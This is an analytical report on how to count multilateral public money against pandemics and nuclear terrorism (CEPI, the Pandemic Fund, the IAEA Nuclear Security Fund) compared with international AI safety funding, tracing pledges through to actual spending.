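# Multilateral spending on catastrophic risk compared with international money for AI safety

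## What is being compared and how public money is counted

Some dangers, such as a pandemic or a terrorist attack with nuclear material, can harm many countries at once. Governments guard against them mostly at home and with their own budgets, but they also pay into joint funds that spend on behalf of all contributors. In the last few years, a handful of governments have begun to fund AI safety research jointly, with far smaller sums. This report compares how much states spend together against catastrophic risks with how much they spend together on AI safety.

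Each fund publishes several figures, and the same fund can look several times larger or smaller depending on which one a reader uses. This section first describes the bodies being compared and then explains what their figures count.

### The funds and the AI safety efforts

CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop. According to CEPI, the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the medical charity Wellcome and the World Economic Forum founded it in Davos. A concept note (CEPI, 2016) planned the launch for January 2017. More than 30 national governments now fund it, along with the European Commission and several foundations. Under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025), these donors elect only four of the twelve voting board members, and the other eight are independent. The donors' Investors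 Council must approve any single investment above $100 million before the board can decide on it.

The Pandemic Fund gives grants to help low- and middle-income countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The World Bank's executive directors approved its creation in June 2022, and it launched that November around the G20 summit in Bali. Governments and a few foundations pay in, and the World Bank holds the money as trustee and houses the staff. A separate board makes the decisions. The fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022) gives nine of the board's 21 votes to donor governments, nine to governments eligible for grants, one to foundations and two to civil society groups. If the board cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the donors present and two-thirds of the recipients and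 civil society members present, so neither side can outvote the other.

The fund gives money to "implementing entities", mostly UN agencies and development banks, to run its projects with the countries concerned. In a typical case, WHO, two development banks and the UN's food and agriculture agency introduced a project for 12 Western Pacific countries in October (WHO, 2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and carries out inspections to guard against military ones, set up the Nuclear Security Fund in 2002. The fund helps states keep nuclear and other radioactive material away from thieves, smugglers and terrorists. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) lists work such as training courses, expert missions to review the protection of nuclear sites, and the loan of 428 pieces of radiation detection equipment. Member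 states supply most of the money, and the European Union and other organisations add to it. The IAEA's Board of Governors approves a four-year Nuclear Security Plan, and the General Conference, which includes all member states, takes note of it.

The closest thing to such a fund for AI is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems. It gives grants, typically of up to £1 million, for research on how to make AI systems act as people intend, known as alignment. The institute lists the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes among the project's backers, along with foundations, investors and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the backers are both public and private, the size of the fund is an upper limit on what states have put into it.

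The other AI effort is a network of national AI safety institutes and their counterparts. Nine countries and the European Union formed it in November 2024, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes its work as exchanging knowledge about how to test advanced AI. Because the network is more a forum than a fund, whether it belongs in a comparison of money depends on how one counts the staff time and facilities its members contribute.

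### From promise to spending

Suppose a single government is a fund's only donor, and that it announces a gift of 100 units. Nearly two years later the money might stand like this:

| Stage | What has happened | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The government has announced its intention to give | 100 |
| Signed contribution | Government and fund have signed a legal agreement for part of the sum; parliament has yet to vote on the rest | 80 |
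| Cash received | The first instalments have reached the fund's account | 50 |
| Approved funding | The fund's board has assigned money to projects, fees and administration | 40 |
| Transfer | The fund has sent cash to the organisation that runs a project | 20 |
| Expenditure | That organisation has paid for staff, equipment and training | 8 |

All six figures are correct on the same day, so a minister can quote 100 and a project manager 8. But comparing one fund's 100 with another's 8 would be meaningless.

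The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) defines a pledge as a contributor's expression of its intention to contribute. A pledge can leave the final amount open. When Britain backed CEPI's next five-year plan in September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced an offer of "up to" £100 million, so Britain could give less without breaking its promise.

A signed contribution is firmer than a pledge, and the Pandemic Fund's rules reflect this. Its board could not approve any project money until at least three contributors had signed agreements totaling $200 million. The nine seats for donor governments are also allocated according to money paid or signed for, although the fund accepted pledge letters in place of agreements when it formed its first board. The equivalent step at the IAEA is simpler. A donor sends a pledge letter, and the agency replies with a formal acceptance.

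Cash received is the easiest stage to verify because it is recorded in a bank account. But money earns interest while it is in the account, so a fund may hold more than its donors have paid in. Donors also often give in their own currencies. The World Bank records past receipts at the dollar amount that arrived and values unpaid instalments at the exchange rate on the reporting date, so the dollar total can change between two reports even if no donor has changed its pledge.

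After the board approves a project, the Pandemic Fund's trustee sends the implementing entity a letter of commitment, and the entity then requests the cash. Approved funding also includes the implementing entities' fees and the costs of running the fund. The trustee's records end when it transfers the cash. Under the governance framework, neither the trustee nor the fund's staff are responsible for how the implementing entity uses the money, and each entity reports on that separately. Expenditure is therefore usually the hardest figure to find, though it is probably the closest to what the public means by "spending".

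Years can pass between the first stage and the last. The Pandemic Fund's board may approve grants until September 2030, the trustee may make transfers for five years after that, and projects may run even longer.

The meaning of "commitment" needs checking wherever it appears, because funders use the word for different stages of funding. CEPI's September 2026 announcement uses "committed" for money that governments have pledged. Under the Pandemic Fund's rules, a commitment comes much later, when the trustee sets aside money for an implementing entity after the board's decision. If governments have pledged 100 units and the trustee has set aside 40, the amount "committed" could therefore be reported as either 100 or 40.

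### Who decides where the money goes

Pooled money comes from several contributors and is spent under one shared set of decisions. Once it is in the pool, nobody can tell which donor's money paid for which project, which is why the invented example above had to have only one donor. CEPI's general fund and the Pandemic Fund both work this way.

Coordinated money looks similar to pooled money in a press release, because governments announce a sum together, but each spends its own share through its own programmes. For example, five countries might declare a joint research effort of 100 units, and each might then give 20 to its own universities. This may have benefits, such as less duplication, but there is no common account and no common decision about any single grant. The distinction matters most for AI safety, where governments have announced both kinds of money.

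Earmarked money falls between a gift to a pooled fund and a donor's own project, because the donor pays into the fund but restricts the money to named activities, places or purposes. The IAEA's *How to Contribute* invites donors to support the nuclear security programme as a whole, the agency's training and demonstration centre, or selected projects from a list. The fund's total counts all these contributions equally, although only money for the whole programme can go wherever the need is greatest.

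The IAEA's *Contributions* defines contributions in kind as donations of goods or services, other than financial contributions. They include staff, equipment, venues and computing. When a government lends an expert for a year, the value of the gift depends on whose price one uses, and some accounts leave such gifts out.

Co-financing is money from other sources that goes to the same project without passing through the fund. It may come from the recipient government's own budget or from a development bank, whose share may be a loan. The Pandemic Fund reports a "leverage ratio" of 6.4 for its first round of projects, meaning 6.4 dollars from other sources for each dollar of its own grants. Adding co-financing to the fund's own spending therefore makes that spending look about seven times as large. The ratio also doesn't separate money the grants attracted from money governments and banks would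 have spent anyway. Co-financing is worth reporting in a separate column.

Money that passes through more than one institution can also be counted twice. CEPI, for example, receives some of its support through a World Bank trust fund. A careless sum could count that money both when it enters the fund and when it reaches CEPI.

### Dues and gifts

The contributions discussed so far are voluntary, so a government may give, reduce or stop them. International organisations also levy assessed contributions, the dues that members owe because they are members. The IAEA funds its regular budget this way and divides the cost among members by a fixed scale similar to the one used for the United Nations' own budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions*.

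The Nuclear Security Fund is outside that system. When the IAEA's board took up the threat of nuclear terrorism in 2002, it chose to pay for the new work with voluntary contributions, and the ceiling on the regular budget did not change, according to that year's IAEA budget document. This made the funding less predictable. In 2024, the IAEA's revenue from assessed contributions rose by 2%, in line with its approved budget, while its voluntary cash contributions across all programmes fell by 11.4%.

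Some of the IAEA's nuclear security work is also funded from its regular budget. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the agency's nuclear security activities as dependent on both the regular budget and voluntary contributions. The Nuclear Security Fund is therefore smaller than what states spend on nuclear security through the IAEA. CEPI, the Pandemic Fund and the Alignment Project have no dues. Comparing only voluntary money treats all four alike but leaves out part of the nuclear spending.

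### Totals since founding and money per year

A stock is the total built up by a certain date, such as all the cash a fund has received since it opened. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the cash it received last year. Funds tend to publish stocks, perhaps because these are larger than flows and never shrink.

Suppose one fund has received 10 units a year for 20 years, and a new one received 50 units in its first and only year. Measured by stock, the total received to date, the old fund is four times the size of the new one (200 against 50). Measured by flow, the amount received per year, the new fund is five times the size of the old one (50 against 10). Comparing the two totals as if they measured yearly effort would be a mistake. It is an easy one to make here because the funds differ in age. The Nuclear Security Fund dates from 2002 and the Pandemic Fund from 2022, and the AI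 safety efforts are younger still.

Cumulative counts of donors can mislead in the same way. The IAEA counts 48 member states that have given to the Nuclear Security Fund since 2002. Only 25 states and the European Union gave between 2020 and 2024.

Figures for a flow of money also need to be labelled with the stage they measure. In a single year a fund may receive a lot of cash and transfer little, or receive little and transfer a lot of money from earlier years. The World Bank's report on the Pandemic Fund lists receipts and transfers separately, giving both the total since founding and the change over the last twelve months for each. Annual figures from different organisations may still cover different months, since the World Bank's year runs from July to June and CEPI's from January to December.

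Multi-year plans are neither stocks nor flows. CEPI's *Invest in innovation* splits the price of its 2027–2031 programme into a part already secured and a larger part that CEPI is still seeking. Dividing the total by five therefore gives the yearly spending that CEPI hopes for, which its donors may or may not fund.

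## How a pledge becomes a payment in the Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund publishes enough detail for a reader to follow real money through the stages that the last section described with 100 invented units. The World Bank, as trustee, reports to the board on what donors have promised and paid, and on how much has left the account. By 30 June 2025, a little over two and a half years after the fund's launch, the World Bank had recorded these totals:

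| Stage | $ million | Share of the first line |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges and signed contributions together | 2,671.95 | 100% |
| Signed contributions | 2,254.95 | 84% |
| Cash received from contributors | 1,731.90 | 65% |
| Approved funding | 925.41 | 35% |
| Transfers | 285.52 | 11% |
| Transfers for projects only | 225.15 | 8% |

For every $100 that governments and foundations had promised, about $8 had reached organisations running projects. The trustee's records don't show how much of that $8 had paid for laboratories or training. These figures compare totals and don't trace particular dollars, because the board can also approve spending from interest the fund has earned.

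### The unsigned American pledge

The United States accounts for the entire $417 million difference between the first two lines. It had pledged $1,117 million and had signed for, and paid, $700 million. The other 27 contributors in the trustee's table had signed agreements for everything they had pledged. The United States was still the largest donor by a wide margin, with 40% of the cash the fund had received from contributors.

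The $1,117 million goes back to July 2024, when the fund was starting a campaign to raise another $2 billion. The U.S. Treasury (2024) announced that the United States would give up to $667 million through 2026, "subject to Congressional appropriations and the availability of funds". Reuters, in *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany*, described this and $54 million from Germany as money that the fund "has raised". By June 2025, Germany had paid its new pledge in full, and the United States had paid $250 million of its $667 million.

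Some of the $667 million was not new. A month before the July announcement, the World Bank already listed an American pledge of $700 million, of which the United States had signed for and paid $450 million, leaving $250 million unsigned. Adding $667 million to the $450 million gives exactly $1,117 million, so the announcement seems to have included the older $250 million. If so, the new promise was worth $417 million, the same amount that was still unsigned a year later.

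The overlap may also have inflated the Pandemic Fund's own headline total. In October 2024, Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reported $982 million in campaign pledges. Other donors added only about $300 million between June 2024 and June 2025, so the campaign total must include all or nearly all of the $667 million American pledge. The trustee had recorded $1.94 billion in pledges and signed contributions before the campaign began. Adding the $982 million gives $2.92 billion, close to the "nearly US$3 billion" in the fund's June 2026 factsheet. The $2.92 billion is almost exactly $250 million more than the trustee's June 2025 total of $2.67 billion, so the fund's figure may include the older American pledge twice. Pledges made since June 2025 or generous rounding could also explain the difference.

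A US pledge signals future support and is not a transaction, because Congress has to approve the money, according to *U.S. Pledges to Upcoming Multilateral Health Replenishments* (2024), a tracker kept by the American health policy research organisation KFF. Other donors can apparently sign agreements for money they will pay over several years. The fund had asked donors to turn their additional pledges into signed agreements by 30 April 2025. At the board's June meeting, the trustee reported about $391 million in new agreements since the previous meeting, according to the minutes (Pandemic Fund, 2025). By then the United States had a new administration, and its representative abstained from a vote on admitting the UN Development Programme as an implementing entity because, according to the minutes, the United States was reviewing its relationships with international organisations.

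Congress has not dropped the fund since then. On 3 February 2026 the president signed the spending law for the 2026 fiscal year. According to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* (2026), the statement accompanying the law includes money for a contribution to the Pandemic Fund "consistent with the fiscal year 2024 level". That level is hard to put in dollars, because the passage KFF quotes from the 2024 statement mentions funding for a contribution but gives no sum. Devex's *US budget matters* gives an upper limit of $615.6 million, the total for global health security, which includes the contributions to both the Pandemic Fund and CEPI. Paying the full $417 million in one year would take about two-thirds of that total.

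An appropriation also only permits a payment, and the administration still has to sign an agreement with the trustee and send the cash. KFF notes that most global health money in the law is available for two years, so the administration probably has until September 2027 to do this. The fund's progress report and board statement of March 2026 and its factsheet of June 2026 mention no new American agreement. The pledge covered the period "through 2026". If that meant the US fiscal year, the pledge expired on 30 September. If it meant the calendar year, the pledge has a few weeks left.

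If the $417 million American pledge never arrived, the fund would be left with the $2,254.95 million in firm contributions it had as of June 2025, and project transfers would be 10% of the total instead of 8%. The pledge therefore explains little of the gap between money promised and money paid. Most of that gap arises after donors sign.

### Instalments, rounds and start-up time

Twelve contributors had signed for a total of $523.06 million that they had not yet paid. The European Commission owed 45% of this. It signed for €427 million, had paid €227 million by June 2024, and paid nothing more in the following twelve months. Because the euro rose, the dollar value of the €200 million it still owed went up from $214 million to $234 million. This added $20 million to the fund's total of pledges and signed contributions without any new pledges.

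Many of the other donors pay in regular instalments. South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, for example, each paid $10 million during the year. An unpaid instalment isn't necessarily late, because the donor and the fund may have agreed on a date years away. The trustee's accounts don't list due dates, so they don't show whether any donor is behind.

The next gap is between the $1,731.90 million that had arrived and the $925.41 million that the board had approved. Applicants asked for more than six times the money available across the first three funding rounds, according to the Pandemic Fund's *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary* (2026), so lack of demand can't be the cause.

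The Pandemic Fund awards money in rounds that take months, and donors' payments accumulate in the meantime. The fund opened its first call for proposals on 3 March 2023 and received 179 proposals by the closing date in May. On 19 July the board approved $338 million for 19 of them. The second round took longer. The fund announced it in December 2023, and the board finished approving projects in October 2024.

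Approved funding as a share of pledges and contributions also depends on the date of the accounts. On 30 June 2025 the fund was in the middle of its third round. Applications from individual countries and groups of countries had closed on 6 June, with 98 proposals requesting $1.9 billion, and the board planned to decide in November. When it met, it approved another $500 million. If the trustee had drawn up its accounts after that meeting, with nothing else changed, the share would have been 53% instead of 35%.

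The largest gap comes after approval. The board had approved $825.97 million for projects, and the trustee had sent out $225.15 million, or 27%. The organisation running a project has to request the cash, and it usually also has to hire staff and arrange purchases with the country's government. In the first round, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Building a Pandemic-Resilient World* (2024), the board awarded the grants in July 2023, the trustee transferred money for them in early 2024, and most projects started between February and July of that year. Suriname planned its official launch event for January 2025, a year and a half after the award. The achievements the fund listed for the projects by then were mostly coordination, planning and procurement.

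A year earlier, in June 2024, the trustee had also transferred 27% of the money approved for projects ($85.80 million of $312.71 million). Transfers nearly tripled over the next year, but approvals grew almost as fast, so the ratio stayed at 27%. We should expect a low ratio from a young fund that keeps adding multi-year projects, and it may not rise much until the fund stops growing.

Implementing entities charge fees for their support, up to a cap of 7%, which some of them consider too low. The trustee pays out these fees faster than project money, and by June 2025 it had paid 57% of the fees that the board had approved. The grant totals that the fund advertises include fees. The $885 million that it reports awarding in its first two rounds consists of $825.97 million for projects and $59.43 million in fees.

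Recipients account for some of the delay. In June 2025 the board reviewed five emergency projects against mpox, a viral disease that had spread in several African countries. Members discussed the speed of execution and "absorption capacities", meaning how much extra money a health system can use well within a given time. The board had fast-tracked these grants, so quick approval does not guarantee that projects will be carried out quickly.

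### The money that waits

The totals above are stocks. The trustee also reports the flows for each year to 30 June, here in millions of dollars:

| | To June 2023 | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from contributors | 1,120.72 | 163.17 | 448.00 |
| Investment income | 20.84 | 70.48 | 77.40 |
| Transfers out | 5.10 | 106.18 | 174.25 |
| Balance held in trust at the end | 1,136.47 | 1,263.95 | 1,615.09 |

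In the year to June 2025, contributors paid in $448 million, the board approved $560.04 million, and the fund paid out $174.25 million. Of the money paid out, $139.35 million was for projects and the rest covered fees and the cost of running the fund. The fund's annual size could therefore be $448 million, $560 million or $174 million, depending on whether one counts contributions, approvals or payments.

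The year's receipts were also unusual because the United States paid $250 million, more than half of the total. Without that payment, the fund would have received $198 million, only a little more than it transferred.

The World Bank invests the fund's unspent money together with the cash of other trust funds it manages, buying short-term, low-risk assets, mostly government securities and money market instruments. These returned 2.46% in the first half of 2025, or roughly 5% a year. The resulting $77.40 million was more than any donor except the United States paid that year. Since the fund opened, investment income has totaled $168.72 million, more than the $99.45 million the board had approved for fees and administration.

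The trustee reports $1,900.61 million in "total resources received", which includes interest equal to about a tenth of what contributors have paid. That interest should be counted when comparing what the fund can spend. Comparisons of what states have given should use the $1,731.90 million contributors have paid, minus roughly $36 million from three private foundations.

Of the $1,615.09 million balance, the board had already assigned $639.89 million to projects, fees and administration, and the remaining $975.20 million was free for new decisions. It's reasonable to keep the assigned money in cash, because an organisation that starts a three-year project wants to know that the third year's money exists. The Pandemic Fund isn't unusual in this. The World Bank (2024) reported holding $18.9 billion in trust at the end of June 2024, of which 40% was committed and awaiting disbursement, the same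 proportion as in the Pandemic Fund a year later.

The Pandemic Fund still held 85% of all the money it had ever received, including interest. Counting its receipts as spending on pandemic preparedness would overstate the money that had reached implementing organisations more than sixfold. At the 2024–25 pace, the trustee would need nine years to pay out the balance, but the pace has been rising, so it will probably take less time.

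### The third round and the Ebola emergency

The balance has shrunk on paper since June 2025. The board approved $500 million for 20 projects in 32 countries at a meeting in Kigali on 19 November 2025, according to the Pandemic Fund's *3rd Call for Proposals* (2025). The fund dates its announcement of the allocations to 12 February 2026, so this round is sometimes listed under 2026. The new grants bring the total from all three rounds to about $1.4 billion for 67 projects. Judging by the first round's timetable, most of the new money would have started to move in mid-2026 at the earliest.

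The third round used about half of the $975 million that had been available. A fourth call opened on 1 April 2026 and includes a pilot for the countries at highest risk. On 17 May the World Health Organization declared the Ebola epidemic in Central and Eastern Africa an international emergency, and by 29 May the board had activated its emergency procedures. The Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026) gives a ceiling of $220.6 million for response grants.

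Twelve days is much faster than the ten months of the second round. The board had adopted the emergency procedures only in June 2025, after its experience with mpox. They allow it to approve money within a week unless a member objects. Members pointed out at the time that the policy would work only if the implementing entities could also switch to their own emergency procedures. The new rules shorten the wait for a decision, but the time between the decision and the spending still depends on those entities.

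### What the $11.5 billion contains

The fund's most prominent figure is much larger than anything in the trustee's accounts. In the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), a statement from the board with a fact sheet attached, the fund has "mobilized" $11.5 billion. The same document breaks the sum down:

| Component | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's own grants | 1.4 | 12% |
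| Co-investment from the recipient countries' own resources | 4.0 | 35% |
| Co-financing from international partners | 6.1 | 53% |

Only the first line passes through the Pandemic Fund. The other $10.1 billion is co-financing in the broad sense used in this report, which gives a leverage ratio of more than seven to one. The total was about $7 billion before the third round, and in *Looking Back 2025, Moving Forward Together* (2025) the fund expected it to reach about $11 billion.

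The $10.1 billion also combines cash and in-kind support. Most of the international part comes from development banks, according to *Strengthening Our Defenses Against Global Health Threats* (2026) by Priya Basu, who heads the fund's staff. Where the co-financing is a loan, the recipient's taxpayers will eventually bear much of the cost that the table lists under international partners.

Not all of the $10 billion has been paid. In its progress report, the fund describes it as "commitments" that its grants have unlocked. Basu reports that by mid-2025, partners had disbursed 45% of the international co-financing for the first two rounds, and recipient countries had disbursed 21.5% of their co-investment. The two rounds had attracted about $6 billion in total, so between $1.3 billion and $2.7 billion must have been paid. If the $6 billion was split between partners and countries in the same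 proportions as the three-round total, the amount paid was about $2.1 billion. Adding the $225 million that the trustee had sent out for projects gives around $2.4 billion, or a third of the portfolio at that date. This may overstate the fund's own spending, since the organisations that received the $225 million had not necessarily spent it.

### Money that would have come anyway

It is harder to establish that the grants caused the other spending than that the spending happened. For example, a development bank might already have agreed to lend a country $70 million for laboratories when the country wins a $10 million Pandemic Fund grant for the same laboratories. If the country lists the loan as co-financing, the ratio is seven to one, even though the grant attracted no money. The ratio would be the same if the bank had agreed to lend only because the grant reduced the country's costs, and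 in that case it would be fair to say the grant attracted the loan.

The pace of payment hints at which case is more common. By mid-2025, partners had paid out 45% of their co-financing, while the trustee had transferred 27% of the fund's own project grants. Basu calls the partners' figure a sign of strong early momentum and notes that most first-round projects were midway through and second-round projects were just starting. But the second round accounts for about two-thirds of the additional money, judging by the size of the grants and the leverage ratios of 6.4 and 7.3 that the fund reports for the two rounds. If co-financing is split between the rounds in that proportion, paying every dollar promised in the first round would bring the figure to only 35%. The partners must then have spent heavily on second-round projects that had barely begun, which would make sense if those projects were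 built around bank programmes already under way. The banks may also be quicker than the fund, or the first round may have had an unusually large share of the co-financing, so this is suggestive at best.

The board's selection of projects also pushes the ratio up. For the third round, it decided to give priority to proposals with higher leverage, other things being equal. The ratio then rose to about eight, with over $4 billion of other money alongside $500 million in grants. A country that already has a large loan can offer more leverage than one that doesn't, so a rising ratio may partly reflect which proposals the board chose rather than what its grants brought about.

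There is reason to think some of the money is new. The fund expects countries to invest alongside its grants, and a finance ministry may release money it would otherwise have refused in order to win a grant. The board has also discussed asking less of the poorest, highest-risk countries, which would have little point if the requirement cost them nothing. Bringing existing money under one plan can be useful too. In 44 of the 47 projects from the first two rounds, participants reported better coordination between ministries and other partners. The board seems to value this, since it is now looking at ways to integrate "existing external funding flows", such as those from development banks. Because that money already exists, "aligned" would describe it better than "mobilised".

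The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of the $10.1 billion would have been spent anyway, which the ratio leaves out. If half would have been, the grants brought in about $3.60 for each dollar granted, compared with about 70 cents if nine-tenths would have been.

The fund could better estimate how much co-financing depends on its grants by looking at the proposals it rejected. In the first round it turned down 160 of 179, and those applicants had also looked for partners. If the banks and governments behind the rejected proposals went ahead with most of the spending anyway, most of the co-financing in the successful ones probably didn't depend on the grant either. The comparison would be imperfect because the board picks the stronger proposals, which may have had firmer backing from the start.

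## How CEPI's multi-year totals translate into annual spending

The World Bank's accounts for the Pandemic Fund show how much money came in and went out each year. CEPI raises money for five-year programmes, so the simplest way to get an annual figure is to divide a programme's total by five. In an overview of its funding dated 29 April 2026, CEPI put contributions since 2017 at $4,327.70 million:

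| Programme period | Contributions, $ million | Divided by five |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 2,112.33 | 422 |
| 2022–2026 | 2,107.24 | 421 |
| 2027–2031 (early contributions only) | 108.13 | too early to average |

CEPI's income was very uneven, although its first two totals differ by only $5 million and average a little over $420 million a year. COVID-19 began to spread around the end of the third year of the first programme, and donors gave $1,728.82 million for vaccines against it, 40% of everything CEPI has raised.

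### Crisis money and standing money

When the pandemic began, CEPI urgently requested $2 billion to develop a vaccine, according to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which raises money for vaccines on the bond markets. The COVID-19 money in CEPI's overview amounts to 86% of that request. The rest of the $4.3 billion pays for what this section calls the core programme: vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever and Nipah, methods for making new vaccines quickly, and the staff and offices CEPI needs whether or not there is a pandemic.

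Core contributions for 2022–2026 average about $340 million a year, or about $1.7 billion over the five years. If none of the early money for 2027–2031 is for COVID-19, the earlier period's split follows by subtraction (in rounded millions of dollars):

| Period | COVID-19 money | Core money | Core money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 1,320 | 790 | 160 |
| 2022–2026 | 410 | 1,700 | 340 |

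Core funding roughly doubled from one period to the next, while COVID-19 money fell by about two-thirds. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the period totals nearly match.

The $422 million average for 2017–2021 probably doesn't match any single year. If donors spread the core money evenly and gave all the period's COVID-19 money in 2020 and 2021, CEPI would have raised $160 million in each of the first three years and $820 million in each of the last two.

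The COVID-19 money belongs in any account of how much governments will pay together once a disaster has started. It also had some lasting value, since experience of making one vaccine quickly helps with the next. But the $340 million is the better measure of what donors pay to prepare for a danger that has not yet arrived.

Even the core programme includes some emergency work. The Bundibugyo virus, an ebolavirus, caused the Ebola emergency of May 2026. CEPI reports that it mobilised staff and money within days and is backing five candidate vaccines, which it hopes will help in this epidemic and later ones. It's hard to say how much of that work is response and how much is preparation.

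### From contributions to spending

The $340 million is the average amount that donors assigned per year, and CEPI may have spent more or less. One way to estimate its spending is to use the amount it expects to have left when the current programme ends.

The 2027–2031 programme, CEPI 3.0, will cost $3.6 billion, of which CEPI had secured $1.1 billion when it launched its appeal. Devex describes the secured part as early pledges plus money carried over from earlier funding to support some of CEPI's existing vaccine programmes. The April overview lists $108 million for the new period. If the early pledges were about that size, CEPI expects to carry roughly $1 billion of older money into 2027.

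Spending in a period equals the money that came in, plus whatever was left from the period before, minus whatever is left at the end. For the core programme in 2022–2026, about $1.7 billion came in and up to $1 billion may be left at the end. The missing number is what CEPI had in hand at the start of 2022. Two extreme cases give a range:

- If CEPI had already spent all its earlier core money by then, its core spending in 2022–2026 comes to about $0.7 billion, or $140 million a year.
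- If it had spent none of the $790 million, the result is about $1.5 billion, or $300 million a year.

Neither extreme is likely, but both are below $340 million. Interest, or COVID-19 money that CEPI later moved to other work, could push the true figure above this range. The estimate also depends on Devex's short description of the $1.1 billion. Still, CEPI has probably spent less on its core programme than donors have assigned to it.

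Vaccine trials, like the Pandemic Fund's projects, need money set aside for later years, so a gap of this kind isn't a sign of failure. Some of the $1 billion may also be instalments that donors have promised but not yet paid.

The $3.6 billion cost of the new programme and the $4.3 billion raised since 2017 overlap by about $1.1 billion, because both include the carried-over money and the early pledges. If CEPI raised everything it is asking for, its contributions from 2017 to 2031 would total about $6.8 billion, rather than the $7.9 billion reached by adding the two figures.

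### Exchange rates, a moved pledge and missing projects

CEPI's footnotes to the overview list several choices that affect the totals, including how it converts currencies. CEPI converts each contribution into dollars at the exchange rate on the date of the pledge and keeps that value, so the date can affect the total. For example, IFFIm valued a 2020 Norwegian pledge of NOK 2 billion at about $200 million, while GlobalCapital's *IFFIm's Doris Herrera-Pol on vaccines and the capital markets* (2020) put it at $219 million. At the rate CEPI used for a new Norwegian pledge in September 2026, the 2020 pledge would be worth $212 million.

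Unlike the World Bank, which revalues unpaid instalments, CEPI uses a method that keeps past totals stable, but those totals can differ from the dollars it receives. If Britain pledged £100 million when the pound was worth $1.34 and paid when it was worth $1.20, CEPI would receive $120 million while its overview still listed $134 million.

Differences of 5% or 10% matter little next to the gap between contributions and spending, but they matter more when comparing two years or two donors, because part of any apparent difference may come from exchange rates.

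According to another footnote, CEPI moved Spain's pledge from one five-year period to the next. This changes the annual averages but not the total since 2017. If the pledge were $50 million, for example, the move would lower the earlier period's average by $10 million a year and raise the later period's by the same amount. Taking the earlier period from an old overview and the later period from a new one would count Spain's pledge twice.

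The overview also leaves out some projects that CEPI funds with partners. Its total is therefore smaller than the combined funding behind the vaccines, but closer to what this report calls pooled money. The Pandemic Fund's headline figure, by contrast, includes co-financing.

### Norwegian money brought forward by bonds

Norway has twice used bonds to get money to CEPI years before paying it. Gavi (2018), a public-private alliance that helps vaccinate children in poorer countries, describes this as raising short-term money on the markets against donors' long-term contributions. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) had done this for Gavi's own vaccination programmes since 2006, and in December 2018 Gavi's board agreed that it could do the same for CEPI.

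The arrangement works like this:

1. Norway signs a legally binding promise to pay IFFIm a fixed sum in instalments over several years.
2. IFFIm sells bonds to investors, who accept them because a government's promise stands behind the repayment.
3. IFFIm gives the proceeds to Gavi, which uses them to support CEPI. CEPI can then pay vaccine developers without waiting for Norway's instalments.
4. Norway pays its instalments over the following years, and IFFIm uses the money to repay the investors.

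Norway first used vaccine bonds to fund CEPI with a pledge of NOK 600 million. Gavi's *New donation will back Vaccine Bonds to fund CEPI's fight* (2019) announced the donation in May 2019, when CEPI's immediate task was to develop vaccines for six diseases. IFFIm sold the bonds on 18 July (Gavi, 2019). Norway's second pledge, NOK 2 billion in 2020, was for COVID-19 vaccines. Norway promised to pay it in ten instalments from 2021 to 2030, and IFFIm raised the money in June 2020.

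The 2019 bonds paid no interest, so investors bought them for less than their face value and profited when IFFIm repaid the full amount. According to AMWatch's *SEB joins Canada's TD Bank to issue NOK vaccination bond*, the repayments are 20% a year from March 2021, and the buyers include a Japanese life insurer and a Norwegian pension fund. If the investors had wanted a return of 2% a year (an invented figure), they would have paid about NOK 558 million for the NOK 600 million of bonds, and the other NOK 42 million would have been the cost of having the money early. Norway's pledge equalled the bonds' face value, so CEPI must have received somewhat less than Norway promised.

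The following table shows when IFFIm raised the money and when the repayments or instalments fall due, assuming that the ten instalments of the second pledge are equal. Amounts are in millions of kroner.

| Year | Face value raised for CEPI | Due on the 2019 bonds | Due from Norway on the 2020 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 to 2025, each year | 0 | 120 | 200 |
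| 2026 to 2030, each year | 0 | 0 | 200 |

IFFIm had raised all the money by the end of 2020, before Norway paid its first instalment on the second pledge. If Norway's payments on the first pledge follow the bond repayments, NOK 1,480 million of the combined NOK 2,600 million falls due in 2022–2026. That is about $157 million at the September 2026 exchange rate, or $31 million a year. Counting contributions by the year Norway pays would add the $157 million to CEPI's income for 2022–2026, although CEPI could have spent the money well before then.

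The year Norway pays is the better guide to the burden on Norwegian taxpayers, but estimates of how much vaccine research took place should use the dates when CEPI received and spent the money. Mixing the two methods would count the same krone twice, once as CEPI's spending in 2020 and again as Norway's contribution in 2028.

The bonds also create more ways to double count. GlobalCapital reports that ten governments had pledged almost $8 billion to IFFIm by 2020. That sum probably includes Norway's pledges for CEPI, so adding it to CEPI's total would count those pledges twice.

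Borrowing clearly made sense for the COVID-19 money, because the world needed a vaccine within a year or two and the instalments ran until 2030. The case is weaker for the standing programme, which needs money over many years. Spending more early leaves less for later unless the donor makes a new pledge.

### The price of the next five years

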